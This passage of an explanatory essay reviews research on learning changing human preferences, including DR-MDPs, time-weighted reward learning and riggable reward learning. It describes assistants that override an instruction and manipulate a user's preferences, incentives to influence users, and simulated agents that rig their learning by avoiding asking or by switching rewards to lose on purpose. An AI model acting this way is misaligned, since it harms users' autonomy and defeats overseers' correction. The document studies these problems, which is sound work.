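and that w is 1 in the first session. By the last session she chooses as if w were 0. She may have decided that waiting time shouldn't matter, so that w really is 0 and her reward function has changed. Or she may still think that it matters and have stopped reading that line. Her w is then still 1, but she treats both patients as if they had waited equally long. For every possible pair of patients, the two accounts give the same scores up to a constant, and so the same choice with the same probability. Adding more comparisons of the same kind would not help, however many days they covered. Nor could we tell from her choices whether she had really changed her mind or had only now worked out what she thought all along, which would be learning.

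If she was tired, a system meant to act on her values should rely on the first session, when she was considering all the information, but if she was forming her views, it should rely on the last. Training methods that give more weight to recent choices would make the right correction only if she was forming her views.

The groups with unstable answers present a similar choice. They may not have settled views yet, in which case Keswani and colleagues suggest showing them more cases and waiting. Or they may prefer to weigh many considerations afresh each time because the stakes for patients are high. In that case, a system could follow their current preferences while pointing out where their answers conflict.

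Keswani and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell why a person's preferences changed, even with choices from several sessions, because the choices don't include the person's reasons. They describe this as an apparently fundamental limitation of learning preferences from choices, and recommend collecting reasons as well. Alice's assistant has the same difficulty if she used to compare calories, price and flavour and now orders by flavour alone. She may no longer care about calories, or she may be too tired in the evening to look at them.

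## Formal models of changing rewards and what they leave unseparated

The dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) is a decision model in which a person's reward function can change and an AI system's actions can affect the change. Carroll and colleagues introduced it in the paper from which Alice comes. It has five parts:

- S is the set of states the outside world can be in, such as what Alice has in her fridge.
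- Θ is the set of cognitive states that Alice can be in. A cognitive state θ is everything in her that affects how she evaluates an action, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the assistant, such as ordering a burger, ordering a salad or doing nothing.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and Alice moves to θ′, if the assistant takes action a when the world is in s and she is in θ.
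- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value that Alice, when she is in θ, places on that step. Each θ has its own reward function.

An ordinary Markov decision process has only one reward function. A DR-MDP has a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state θ, and each can evaluate any step, including steps taken while Alice is in another cognitive state. If θ_1 is her cognitive state in the first month and θ_3 is her state in the third, then R_θ1 can give a low value to a burger the assistant orders in the third month. The model can therefore represent her instruction to refuse later requests, which made no sense for a person who adopts her future rewards as her own. It can't represent how she feels about changing, because R_θ doesn't depend on her next cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest letting reward functions evaluate changes from one reward function to another.

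### One symbol for several causes

The DR-MDP has no counterpart to the planner p. Its actions are the assistant's, and Alice's own actions are part of the transition dynamics. Her biases therefore end up in R_θ.

This follows from how Carroll and colleagues define a reward function. Informally, R_θ is the output of a state-of-the-art reward-learning technique applied to Alice while she is in θ, to learn how she would evaluate each possible step. Current techniques generally assume that people are Boltzmann-rational and fully informed, so their output mixes what people want with the mistakes they make. It may represent people who click on clickbait as preferring it, or a weak chess player as trying to lose.

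For Alice, such a technique returns Δ = +1 in the third month whatever caused the change, as the standard Boltzmann model did. The DR-MDP then records only that she moved from θ_1 to θ_3 and that her reward function changed. A reward change in a DR-MDP may therefore be preference drift, learning or error.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this. They think it would be strange to speak of a reward change when only a person's beliefs about the world have changed, and debatable to do so when someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another. But to keep beliefs and fullness out of the reward function, a technique would have to separate them completely from preferences, and they doubt that any technique can. They therefore count any change that the technique can't separate from the reward as a reward change. With a better technique, some of Alice's reward changes would no longer count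 as reward changes.

Separating out beliefs also requires a value judgement. Suppose a technique could treat Alice's beliefs as part of the state s instead of θ. If designers rewarded the assistant for satisfying her, it could earn high reward by giving her comforting false beliefs. The designers could prevent this by evaluating each meal as Alice would if her beliefs were correct, but no fact about Alice determines whether they should.

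Carroll and colleagues also consider whether an assistant could use a person's "true reward function" instead, and they see two ways to get it. The technique could correct Alice's feedback for every bias, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is an obstacle to this. Or Alice could give feedback that needs no correction, but she would have to resemble the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", who knows and perceives everything. So even if Alice has a true reward function that never changes, the reward functions people can learn from her will probably seem to change.

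### Learning the rewards and how they change

Most of the paper takes the reward functions and their dynamics as known. Carroll and colleagues say that this strengthens their conclusions, because the problems they find would remain even with full knowledge. An appendix sketches how somebody might obtain that knowledge, in a procedure called Algorithm 1:

1. Collect a group of people who between them are in every cognitive state in Θ, along with records of how people's situations and cognitive states have changed over time.
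2. For each θ, pool everyone who is currently in θ and run a reward-learning technique on the pool. The output is R_θ.
3. Estimate the transition function T from the records.

Pooling helps when there is little data on any one person. Thirty people who share a cognitive state provide as many choices in one evening as Alice does in a month. But the procedure requires that different people can share a cognitive state, at least with respect to their reward functions, and that cognitive states change in the same way in everybody. The records must also cover every transition, and the observer must be able to see which cognitive state each person is in.

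That last requirement assumes away most of the problem. Suppose the observer can't see cognitive states and sorts people by what they order, putting everyone who orders fast food 73% of the time in θ_3. Of 100 such people, 50 have come to like fast food and will keep ordering it. The other 50 are giving in to temptation during a stressful month and will return to 27% the next month. Algorithm 1 would assign Δ = +1 to all of them and estimate that anyone in θ_3 has a 50% chance of returning to θ_1 within a month, which is wrong for everyone in the group.

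With a longer record, the observer would see that the model was wrong. After a month, 50 people would still be in θ_3, and the model would predict that 25 of them were about to leave, but none would leave. The observer could then split θ_3 into a lasting state and a passing one, but still couldn't tell which of the two was a change in taste, since temptation can last for years and a craze for burgers can be over in a month.

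The closest existing procedure that Carroll and colleagues know of comes from *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). In its simulations, the observer has to infer θ from each user's history. But the procedure assumes that users are Boltzmann-rational, so the observer already knows the planner.

### Bob and Diana

An assistant that knew every part of the DR-MDP might still not know what to do. Carroll and colleagues show this with two examples that use the same numbers. In one, a system can show conspiracy content to a user, Bob, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In the other, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired.

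| Whose evaluation | System does nothing | System acts |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state; Diana when tired | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist; Diana when energised | −100 | 100 |

Each row applies regardless of the person's state at the time. For example, when Diana is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her the next time she is tired, although she knows she won't want the nudge then. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Both examples are normatively ambiguous.

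Most people would say that the system should leave Bob alone, and many would say that the trainer should nudge Diana. But the two DR-MDPs are identical apart from the names of the states and actions, so any rule that takes only the formal model as input must treat Bob and Diana alike. If both judgements are right, the rule will be wrong about one of them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the correct behaviour may be unidentifiable from the structure of a DR-MDP. They don't insist that the trainer should nudge Diana, and note that doing so may be paternalistic.

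The models would distinguish Bob from Diana if designers added a variable for whether the content is true. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result partly depends on incomplete descriptions, but argue that designers can't include everything relevant in practice, and that reward learning could plausibly produce similar numbers in cases that people judge differently. This seems right for a system that handles millions of open-ended requests. But Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers themselves, so the example shows that such pairs can exist, not how often they do.

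### Eight objectives

To decide what an assistant should do, its designers have to choose a function U(ξ) that scores a whole trajectory ξ, meaning the full sequence of states, cognitive states and actions. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing. The last column of the table shows what each would do with Bob if he starts in his natural state and the system plans three or more steps ahead. (The myopic objective looks only one step ahead by definition.)

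| Objective | How it evaluates the assistant's actions | What the observer must infer | What happens to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's reward function at each moment | Current and future rewards | Sees conspiracy content |
| Final reward | By the reward function the person ends up with | The final reward | Sees conspiracy content |
| Initial reward | By the reward function the person starts with | The initial reward | Left alone |
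| Natural shifts reward | By the reward functions the person would have had without the AI | The no-AI counterfactual | Left alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the AI must not alter how the person's reward function evolves | Current and future rewards, and the no-AI counterfactual | Left alone |
| Myopic reward | By the current reward function, one step at a time | The current reward | Left alone |
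| Privileged reward | By one reward function that designers consider correct | The privileged reward | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable reward function must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing | All reachable rewards | Left alone |

The real-time objective, for instance, gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 if the system shows Bob conspiracy content three times, and 30 if it does nothing. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning optimise something close to real-time reward, while the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback optimises something closer to final reward.

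Because Diana's DR-MDP is the same as Bob's, the five objectives that leave Bob alone also leave Diana inactive, and the two that nudge Diana also turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Privileged reward can get both cases right only if someone decides beforehand to trust Bob's natural state and Diana's energised one.

Once designers have chosen U, they can turn the DR-MDP into an ordinary Markov decision process with a fixed reward by again putting the whole history in the state. This works for all eight objectives, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

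Seven of the objectives use whatever the reward-learning technique outputs, including its mistakes, regardless of why a reward function changed. Privileged reward is the exception, and Carroll and colleagues give the correction of cognitive biases as one example of it. If Alice's temptation grew, the reward function to privilege is R_θ1, because R_θ3 misrepresents her preferences, but if she read a sound study about fast food, R_θ3 is the better guide. To use this objective well, designers have to determine why the reward function changed, which they can't do from behaviour alone.

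ParetoUD offers a useful way around that question only if the list of reachable reward functions is short. The objective permits only policies that every version of Alice would accept (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"). Among these, it picks one that no other policy improves on for some versions without being worse for another. The assistant could look for a cheaper delivery service, for example, because Alice would welcome that in both months. But an observer who doesn't know Alice's planner can't rule out the negative of any reward function. If R and −R are both on the list, a policy must earn at least as much as doing nothing under each. Earning at least as much under −R means earning no more under R, so the policy must earn exactly the same as doing nothing. If every reward function on the list has its negative there too, the assistant may do only things that make no difference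 to Alice under any of them.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on the DR-MDP and propose that designers regulate how AI systems shape people's preferences, instead of just satisfying the preferences people have. In the July 2026 version, they draw a similar lesson from the DR-MDP results, arguing that robustness alone makes alignment trivial unless designers add some account of how to evaluate changes in preference.

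### Missing facts and missing values

An assistant that gets Alice's request in the third month doesn't know why her orders changed, which is a question of fact. It also doesn't know which of her wishes should count if those from the first month conflict with those from the third, which is a question of values. The DR-MDP was built to study the question of values, but because θ combines all the causes of change, the model can make that question look bigger than it is.

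If we knew that Alice's temptation had grown, we would not have to choose between an earlier and a later Alice. Her reward function would be the same in both months, and R_θ1 and R_θ3 would differ only because the technique had wrongly treated temptation as preference. If we knew that her beliefs had changed, the earlier and later Alice would disagree about the facts but want the same outcomes, so whichever had the facts right could decide. They want different outcomes only if her preferences drifted.

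People's views on how to treat Bob and Diana might also depend on judgements about learning and error, which rely on information that θ doesn't record separately. People who would protect Bob probably assume that conspiracy content gives him false beliefs, and people who would nudge Diana probably assume that tiredness keeps her from doing what she really wants.

But some conflicts would remain even if an assistant knew exactly why a person's rewards had changed. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Their character, also called Derek, has a great ambition to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life and want to give it up. Derek need not be misinformed or tempted at either time, since he wanted to be a poet despite the unhappiness. An assistant that knew all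 of this would still have to decide whether his ambition or his later unhappiness matters more.

Even if everyone agreed that an assistant should follow a person's latest tastes and disregard temptation and false beliefs, Alice's assistant would still lack the facts it needs to decide whether to order the burger. Keswani and colleagues make a similar point from their kidney study. They ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, both or neither, and answer that it depends on whether the change was arbitrary or came from adopting new values.

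### Models that decide the cause in advance

Other researchers have modelled changing rewards since 2024, mostly by assuming that when people's choices change, their rewards have changed. Shehab and colleagues use an algorithm that looks for the fewest reward switches. They mention changing preferences, environmental conditions and task requirements as causes, but their model represents all three as a change in the reward.

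Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, make the same assumption in a method for training language models. Developers often train these models on pairs of responses for which somebody has said which response is better. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that a person prefers response a to response a′ with probability σ(r(a) − r(a′)), which is the formula for Alice's choice between two meals. Son and colleagues let the reward r depend on the date as well. They then estimate the current reward by weighting each past choice by

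γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the current date, t is the date of the choice, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The smaller γ is, the faster old choices lose their influence.

Suppose Alice ordered fast food 27% of the time for sixty evenings and then 73% of the time for thirty. If all ninety evenings count equally, a Boltzmann model gives Δ of about −0.3. If recent evenings are weighted more heavily, with the γ = 0.95 that Son and colleagues use in several of their experiments, an order from a month ago counts about a fifth as much as last night's, and Δ comes out at about +0.6. This weighting corrects the sign if her tastes changed, because the true value is now +1. If her temptation grew instead, the true value is still −1, and the weighting turns an estimate with the right sign into one with the wrong sign.

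Son and colleagues prove a guarantee for their method that depends on a "variation budget" B, an upper limit on how far the reward parameters move in total. They assume that B is known, and they set

γ = 1 − √(B/(dT))

where d is the number of parameters. With no drift, B could be zero, so γ would be 1 and old choices would count as much as new ones. The right setting for Alice therefore depends on how much of the change in her orders was drift, which is what we wanted to find out. (Another of their assumptions, which they label "identifiability", only picks out one set of parameters among those that represent the same preferences. It has nothing to do with causes.)

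The guarantee is also weaker than it would be for a fixed reward. With n choices, the limit on the method's regret is proportional to √B/n^(1/4), compared with 1/√n for standard methods with a fixed reward. Even if B stays the same, halving the limit takes sixteen times as many choices, whereas with a fixed reward it takes four times as many. If B grows faster than the square root of n, as it would if people's tastes drifted at a steady pace, the limit doesn't shrink.

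In one experiment, the researchers trained a version of the language model Llama 2 on survey answers that moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Their method then predicted the final country's preferences with above 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for methods that assume fixed preferences. In other tests, they switched abruptly from one automated judge of responses to another, and the gap reached 20 percentage points when most labels changed shortly before the end. When nothing changed, the method did as well as the standard one.

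These tests don't show how well the method works with other kinds of change. Son and colleagues created the drift by changing where the labels came from and scored each method against the newest labels, so the most recent choices were correct by design. If someone's latest choices were lapses, a fair test would use the older labels. They also list new information among the reasons that preferences change, so what they call preference drift includes learning.

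*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows a person's preference to change in every round. The person sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees only her action, responds, and then learns how much reward they earned together. The person and the assistant have to develop a shared code. For example, she might learn to press one button when she wants something healthy and another when she wants a burger, while the assistant learns what each button means.

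The paper gives efficient learning algorithms for both sides. In the long run, the pair's average reward is at least about 63% (exactly 1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed code would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. The guarantee holds for any sequence of preferences fixed before the interaction begins, so the assistant can't influence them.

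This model can let Alice's preferences change at any time because it rules out the other explanations for her choices. She always knows what she wants, so she has nothing to learn about her tastes, and she chooses her button by the algorithm, so she is never tempted. The assistant also doesn't have to work out whether a burger was good for her, because it sees the reward after each round. A real assistant would need another way to measure the reward, perhaps by asking Alice how satisfied she is, and her biases would then affect the measurement.

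*Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) comes closer to treating the cause as an open question. In it, a chatbot maintains a picture of the user over a long conversation, and with each new observation it must revise the picture, preserve it, or isolate the observation from it. (The paper uses "persona drift" for the chatbot straying from what the user wants, not for a change in the user.) If Alice asks for a burger after a terrible day, the chatbot should perhaps isolate the request. But doing so correctly requires identifying the burger as a lapse, and a decision to revise the picture doesn't distinguish new tastes from new beliefs.

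Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. In these terms, Alice's temptation is a short-term want that conflicts with something she values more deeply. Both are preferences, so the temptation is not an error. This may describe her experience better than a model with one reward function and a bias, but it doesn't make the layers easier to infer. If the longer-term layers contribute Δ to her choice and the short-term want contributes b, we can still infer only the sum from her orders.

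### Whether there is a true reward to find

All of this may rest on a mistake, if people don't have reward functions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, and may do so differently in different contexts. It also argues that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. Alice may care about her health and about the pleasure of eating but have no rate at which she would trade one for the other. In that case, she doesn't prefer either the burger or the salad, and she doesn't value them equally, so Δ = −1 describes a precise preference that she doesn't have.

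Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people construct preferences when asked about them. People view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the probabilities are identical. Their expressed preferences also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. After making a choice, people often come to value the chosen option more, especially if their preference was initially weak or uncertain.

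This makes it awkward to define R_θ as the output of a reward-learning technique. A technique based on Alice's choices between meals and one based on the prices she gives them might return different reward functions on the same evening, even though her cognitive state was the same. Carroll and colleagues anticipate part of the objection, saying that it is questionable whether a single true reward function exists and that the ones people can learn are the best available. But if the objection is right, calling Alice's reward unidentifiable would be misleading, because it suggests there is a fact that more or better data might reveal.

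The objection affects some explanations of Alice's third month more than others. Whether she believes that fast food is harmless is a fact about her, even if she has no settled preferences. The distinction between preference drift and error is more vulnerable, because calling her desire for a burger a temptation assumes that she has a reward function from which it departs. If she works out what she wants afresh each evening, there may be no such function.

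The assistant still has to respond to Alice. It can order the burger, refuse, remind her of her instruction or ask what has changed, and doing nothing is also a response. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that systems need some standard for what to do. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow the normative ideal of a good assistant, under standards that the people affected negotiate and agree on, instead of trying to satisfy one person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues, who still write in terms of rewards, are cautiously optimistic for a related reason. People generally help one another acceptably even though they have no theory of how to help someone whose preferences change.

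Such a standard requires less inference than a reward function does. The assistant needs to know only enough about Alice to choose among a few responses, one of which is to ask her. But it would still need to know something about why her request changed, since that affects which response is right. The standard would also have to specify whether her earlier instruction binds her later self, and under this proposal Alice would not be the only one to decide that.

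## When the learning system influences the person

The assistant itself may have caused Alice's request to change. In the full version of the example, Carroll and colleagues suppose that developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health makes her more satisfied than continually encouraging her to eat well. It therefore ignores her first instruction and supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied. She approves of this outcome, although it might have horrified her before the assistant influenced her.

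So far the assistant has only watched Alice. Once it also affects her, an observer has more explanations for her behavior to tell apart, and must do so using data that the assistant helped produce.

### A baseline that nobody observes

To say that the assistant influenced Alice, we need to know how she would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues call this the natural reward evolution. They assume that the assistant has an inaction policy, π_noop, which does nothing at every step. The natural reward evolution is the probability of each possible sequence of cognitive states under that policy:

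P(θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

Here H is the number of steps. A policy influences the reward if it leads to a different distribution. An objective gives an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal under that objective influences the reward. Influence in this sense can be good. For example, the assistant influences Alice if it tells her about a sound study she would never otherwise have read and her evaluations change as a result.

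But Alice did use the assistant, so nobody saw what those months would have been like without it. Her first month is a poor substitute, because she might have changed anyway. People who never used an assistant are also a poor substitute, because people who ask for help with their diet probably differ from those who don't.

It is also unclear what doing nothing means. The assistant might stay silent when Alice asks for ideas, refuse to place any order, or never have existed, in which case she might have used a competitor's assistant. Each gives a different natural evolution. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, and they think designers should be especially cautious about influence in settings where inaction is hardest to define.

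The definition can also miss influence, because it compares only probabilities. Suppose Alice's employer is about to assign her at random to one of two teams, one that loves fast food and one that avoids it, and she will pick up her team's tastes. If the assistant secretly switched her to the other team after the draw, it would reverse her future tastes in every case. Yet she would still have a 50% chance of acquiring each taste, so under the definition the assistant would have no influence.

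### Estimates that shape their own evidence

The assistant decides what to suggest based on its estimate of what Alice wants. Its suggestions affect what she orders, and it then uses her orders to revise its estimate.

Suppose that Alice's Δ stays at −1 and she gets no suggestions in the first month. At the end of each month, the assistant takes the log-odds of her fast-food orders as its estimate of Δ. Its suggestions then shift her choices the following month, so that her log-odds equal Δ plus half of that estimate. Her log-odds go from −1 to −1.5, then −1.75, and settle at −2. Her share of fast food falls from 27% to 18%, then 15%, and settles at 12%. Each month's orders seem to confirm the assistant's estimate and strengthen it a little, until it shows her preference for the healthy meal as twice as strong as it really is.

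An observer who suspects this could try to correct for it. Write L_n for her log-odds in month n and k for the strength of the suggestions, so that

L_{n+1} = Δ + k·L_n

If Δ is constant, the first three months determine both k and Δ. They give −1.5 = Δ − k and −1.75 = Δ − 1.5k, so k = 0.5 and Δ = −1. But if Δ can differ from month to month, any value of k fits.

| Strength of suggestions, k | Δ in month 1 | Δ in month 2 | Δ in month 3 | What happened |
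|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.75 | Suggestions did nothing, and she moved towards healthy food by herself |
| 0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | She didn't change, and suggestions account for the whole trend |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | She moved towards fast food, and suggestions more than hid it |

So the observer can't even tell which direction she was moving in. Assuming a constant Δ helps only while her behaviour is still changing. Once it has settled at −2, each new month gives the same equation, −2 = Δ − 2k, so more months of data don't help.

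A second difficulty arises if the assistant always does the same thing in the same circumstances. Suppose it suggests fast food every evening Alice works late and on no other evening. She orders fast food on 73% of the late evenings and 27% of the rest, a difference of 2 in log-odds. That difference is the effect of working late plus the effect of the suggestion, and the observer can't separate them because the two always occur together.

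Some deterministic rules still allow a partial comparison. If the assistant makes a suggestion whenever Alice has worked more than nine hours, the observer can compare evenings when she worked slightly more than nine hours with evenings when she worked slightly less. Provided nothing else changes abruptly at nine hours, this shows the effect of a suggestion after a workday of about that length, but not after a twelve-hour day.

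### Who caused the change and what kind of change it was

Suppose these difficulties were solved. Researchers take a large group of people like Alice, all of whom order fast food 27% of the time, and withhold the assistant's suggestions from a random half. By the third month, the people without suggestions order it 45% of the time, and those with suggestions order it 73% of the time. On average, then, 18 points of the 46-point increase among people with suggestions would have happened without them, and the suggestions caused the other 28.

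These averages don't show how the suggestions affected any one person. Among 100 people on one evening, the suggestions may have changed only 28 orders, all from healthy food to fast food. Or they may have changed 82, with 55 people switching to fast food and 27 switching to healthy food. In both cases, 45% of people would order fast food without suggestions and 73% would with them.

The averages also don't show what kind of change took place. In log-odds, 45% is −0.2 and 73% is +1, so the suggestions raised Δ + b by 1.2. Drift, learning or error could each explain that rise. Each could also explain the 18-point change that would have happened anyway, which makes six possibilities.

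| Kind of change | Would have happened anyway | Happened because of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Preference drift | Her new colleagues give her a taste for burgers | Months of suggestions give her a taste for burgers |
| Learning | She reads that burgers do her less harm than she thought | The assistant tells her that burgers do her less harm than she thought |
| Error | Stress at work makes her give in more often | Suggestions arrive when she is hungriest, so she gives in more often |

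Several of these can be true at once. Whatever produced the 45% may also no longer affect the people who reach 73%. For example, Alice might have become stressed and given in to temptation without the assistant, but with it she might be calm and misinformed. Temptation would then play no part in her 73%.

The source of a change and its kind matter for different decisions. The developers can tell from the 28 points that their product affects what people eat. To decide whether to withdraw the suggestions, they also need to know what kind of change it is. The suggestions are presumably worth keeping if they work by giving Alice true information about food, but not if they work by catching her when she is hungry. If the temptation came from stress at work, the assistant didn't cause it but could still help her with it.

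### Three accounts of an overridden person

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe the same ambiguity in terms of planners and rewards. They start with a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, observes them buying the products, and naively infers that they really like those products.

The model has two copies of every situation. In one, the person behaves as she would if left alone. In the other, the system has overridden her, and she follows the best policy for a different reward function, R^a, that the system chose. The system decides at the start which copy she is in, and nothing she does can move her to the other. Overriding covers anything from advertisements and propaganda to drug injections and brain surgery.

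Let R be the reward function Alice has when she is left alone, which favours health, and let R^a be one that favours fast food. The construction combines two candidate reward functions with two candidate planners. The first reward function is R in both copies. The second, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "twisted", is R when she is left alone and R^a when the system has overridden her. The first planner is fully rational in both copies. The second is rational when she is left alone but produces the fast-food policy when she is overridden, whatever her reward function is. Three of the four combinations fit what Alice does.

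| Planner | Reward function | Account of the overridden Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Rational in both copies | Twisted | She now wants fast food and pursues it rationally |
| Rational only when left alone | Twisted | The system controls what she does, and by coincidence this is what she now wants |
| Rational only when left alone | R in both copies | She still wants to be healthy, and the system makes her act against it |
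| Rational in both copies | R in both copies | None, because she would eat healthily in both copies |

The assistant caused preference drift if she now wants fast food and pursues it rationally, but it caused an error if she still wants to be healthy. The error may be a false belief that the assistant gave her, since the planner includes her beliefs.

Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her policy has high regret under that function. The system has overridden Alice if her reward function is still R, because she does badly by R, but not if it is the twisted one, because she is then doing as well as possible. Whether it overrode her therefore depends on which decomposition is right, and her behavior is the same under all three.

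Regret compares Alice with the best that the assistant could have brought about, whereas natural reward evolution compares her with how she would have been if the assistant had done nothing. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, a system that fails to make a person perfectly rational therefore counts as overriding her under the regret definition. This includes an assistant that stays silent and leaves Alice to her ordinary temptations, even though it has no influence on her when judged by natural reward evolution.

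### Why overriding can pay

A system that is trying to serve Alice might still choose to override her. Suppose it thinks that her reward function is almost certainly R, but gives a small probability ε to the twisted one. If it leaves her alone, the two reward functions agree, and either way she gets the value that R assigns to her life, say 10. If it overrides her, the expected value is

ε × (value of the overridden life by R^a) + (1 − ε) × (value of the overridden life by R)

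The system can choose R^a freely, so it can look for a reward function that is very easy to satisfy and whose pursuit does little damage to R. Fast food would do too much damage. But suppose the system could make Alice crave pictures of burgers, which cost nothing to supply. She would look at them every evening and still eat almost as well as before. If ε is 1%, the pictures are worth 100 by R^a, and her life is still worth 9.5 by R, overriding her gives

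0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.4

which is more than the 10 she gets if left alone. With these numbers, overriding pays as long as her life keeps a value of more than about 9.1 by R, even though the system is 99% sure that the craving is no part of what she wants.

We can't get the value of 100 from observing Alice. She can't move between the two copies, so dividing all the rewards in the overridden copy by ten wouldn't change anything she does. The pictures would then be worth 10, and overriding her would give 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 9.5, which is less than 10. Rescaling was the mildest of the ambiguities when the assistant only had to choose between two meals, but here it determines whether the assistant overrides her. Armstrong and Mindermann limit the reward for each step to between −1 and 1, which caps the scale but doesn't determine it.

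When a person is not fully rational, a system has a reason to override her even if it is certain about her reward function R. If temptation reduces the value of Alice's life from 10 to 8, the system can gain 2 by turning her into a perfect maximiser of R. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of an argument that a robot shouldn't blindly obey an irrational human. They add that their formalism doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination.

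Once the system has overridden Alice, her new behaviour should not change its beliefs about her reward function. All three accounts predict that behaviour, so the twisted reward should keep its probability of 1%. But a system that assumes she is always rational can accept only the account in which she now wants the pictures, so it would treat her behaviour as proof that she does.

A system that maximises a person's later satisfaction can have an incentive to influence her even without any such uncertainty. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a person with two possible reward functions who can't switch back once the system has switched her. If her long-run average reward can be higher after the switch than it could ever be without it, influencing her is optimal for any system that plans far enough ahead. Suppose Alice rates her evenings at 6 while the assistant encourages her to eat well.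 If it spends ten evenings soothing her worries, she rates those evenings at 4 and every later evening at 8. The assistant loses 20 points over the first ten evenings and then gains 2 per evening, so influencing her raises the total if it plans more than twenty evenings ahead.

A shorter horizon would remove this incentive, but it can create others. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets an immediate response but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead will avoid it.

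Influence can also prevent a change. An assistant that always maximises Alice's first-month reward function may have a reason to steer her back whenever her tastes begin to change. Her orders might then stay near 27% for years, and an observer who didn't know about the steering would conclude that her tastes were never likely to change.

### Learning that the system cannot steer

One response is to design the learning process so that the system gains nothing by manipulating it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what to pursue while already pursuing it, and defines two conditions.

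A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions may reveal but can't alter. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives the probability of each reward function R in each possible environment μ, such that

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | history)

where the sum runs over all the environments. The environment here includes the people in it and how they would answer questions. The agent also needs a prior, which says how probable each environment is before it has seen anything.

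Unriggability is a weaker condition. A learning process is unriggable if the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. This resembles the test for unbiased learning in Alice, whose expected next revision was always zero, but here it applies to the agent's conclusions about what to pursue.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate both conditions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever answer that parent gives. Being a banker is easier and gives a reward of 10, while being a doctor gives 1. The child always follows the same rule, but whether that rule meets the conditions depends on the prior.

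| What the child believes about the parents | The learning process is |
|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | Riggable |

If the parents answer independently, asking either one gives a 50% chance of each career, so the child can't change the odds by choosing whom to ask. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the career.

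A chess example shows how an agent could exploit such a process. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is supposed to be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can switch the reward to the other side's victory. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the switch. Secretly swapping Alice's two teams exploits the same loophole.

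Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated agents on a small grid with the father near the starting square and the mother further away. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. They compared an agent that adopted the first answer it got with one that treated the mother's answer as correct whether or not it asked her. The last two columns show both agents' scores judged by the mother's answer.

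| Parents' answers | What the first-answer agent does | Reward it expects | Reward it really gets | Reward of the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor, known in advance | Walks to the mother to hear what it already knows | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor, known in advance | Avoids asking and takes the banker's money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent and unknown | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
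| In agreement but unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The agent that avoids asking is the most worrying for Alice. An assistant built like this would not ask what she wants for dinner if it expected her answer to be hard to satisfy. The walk to the mother is wasteful because going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can lead to such a sacrifice if we relabel its reward functions suitably.

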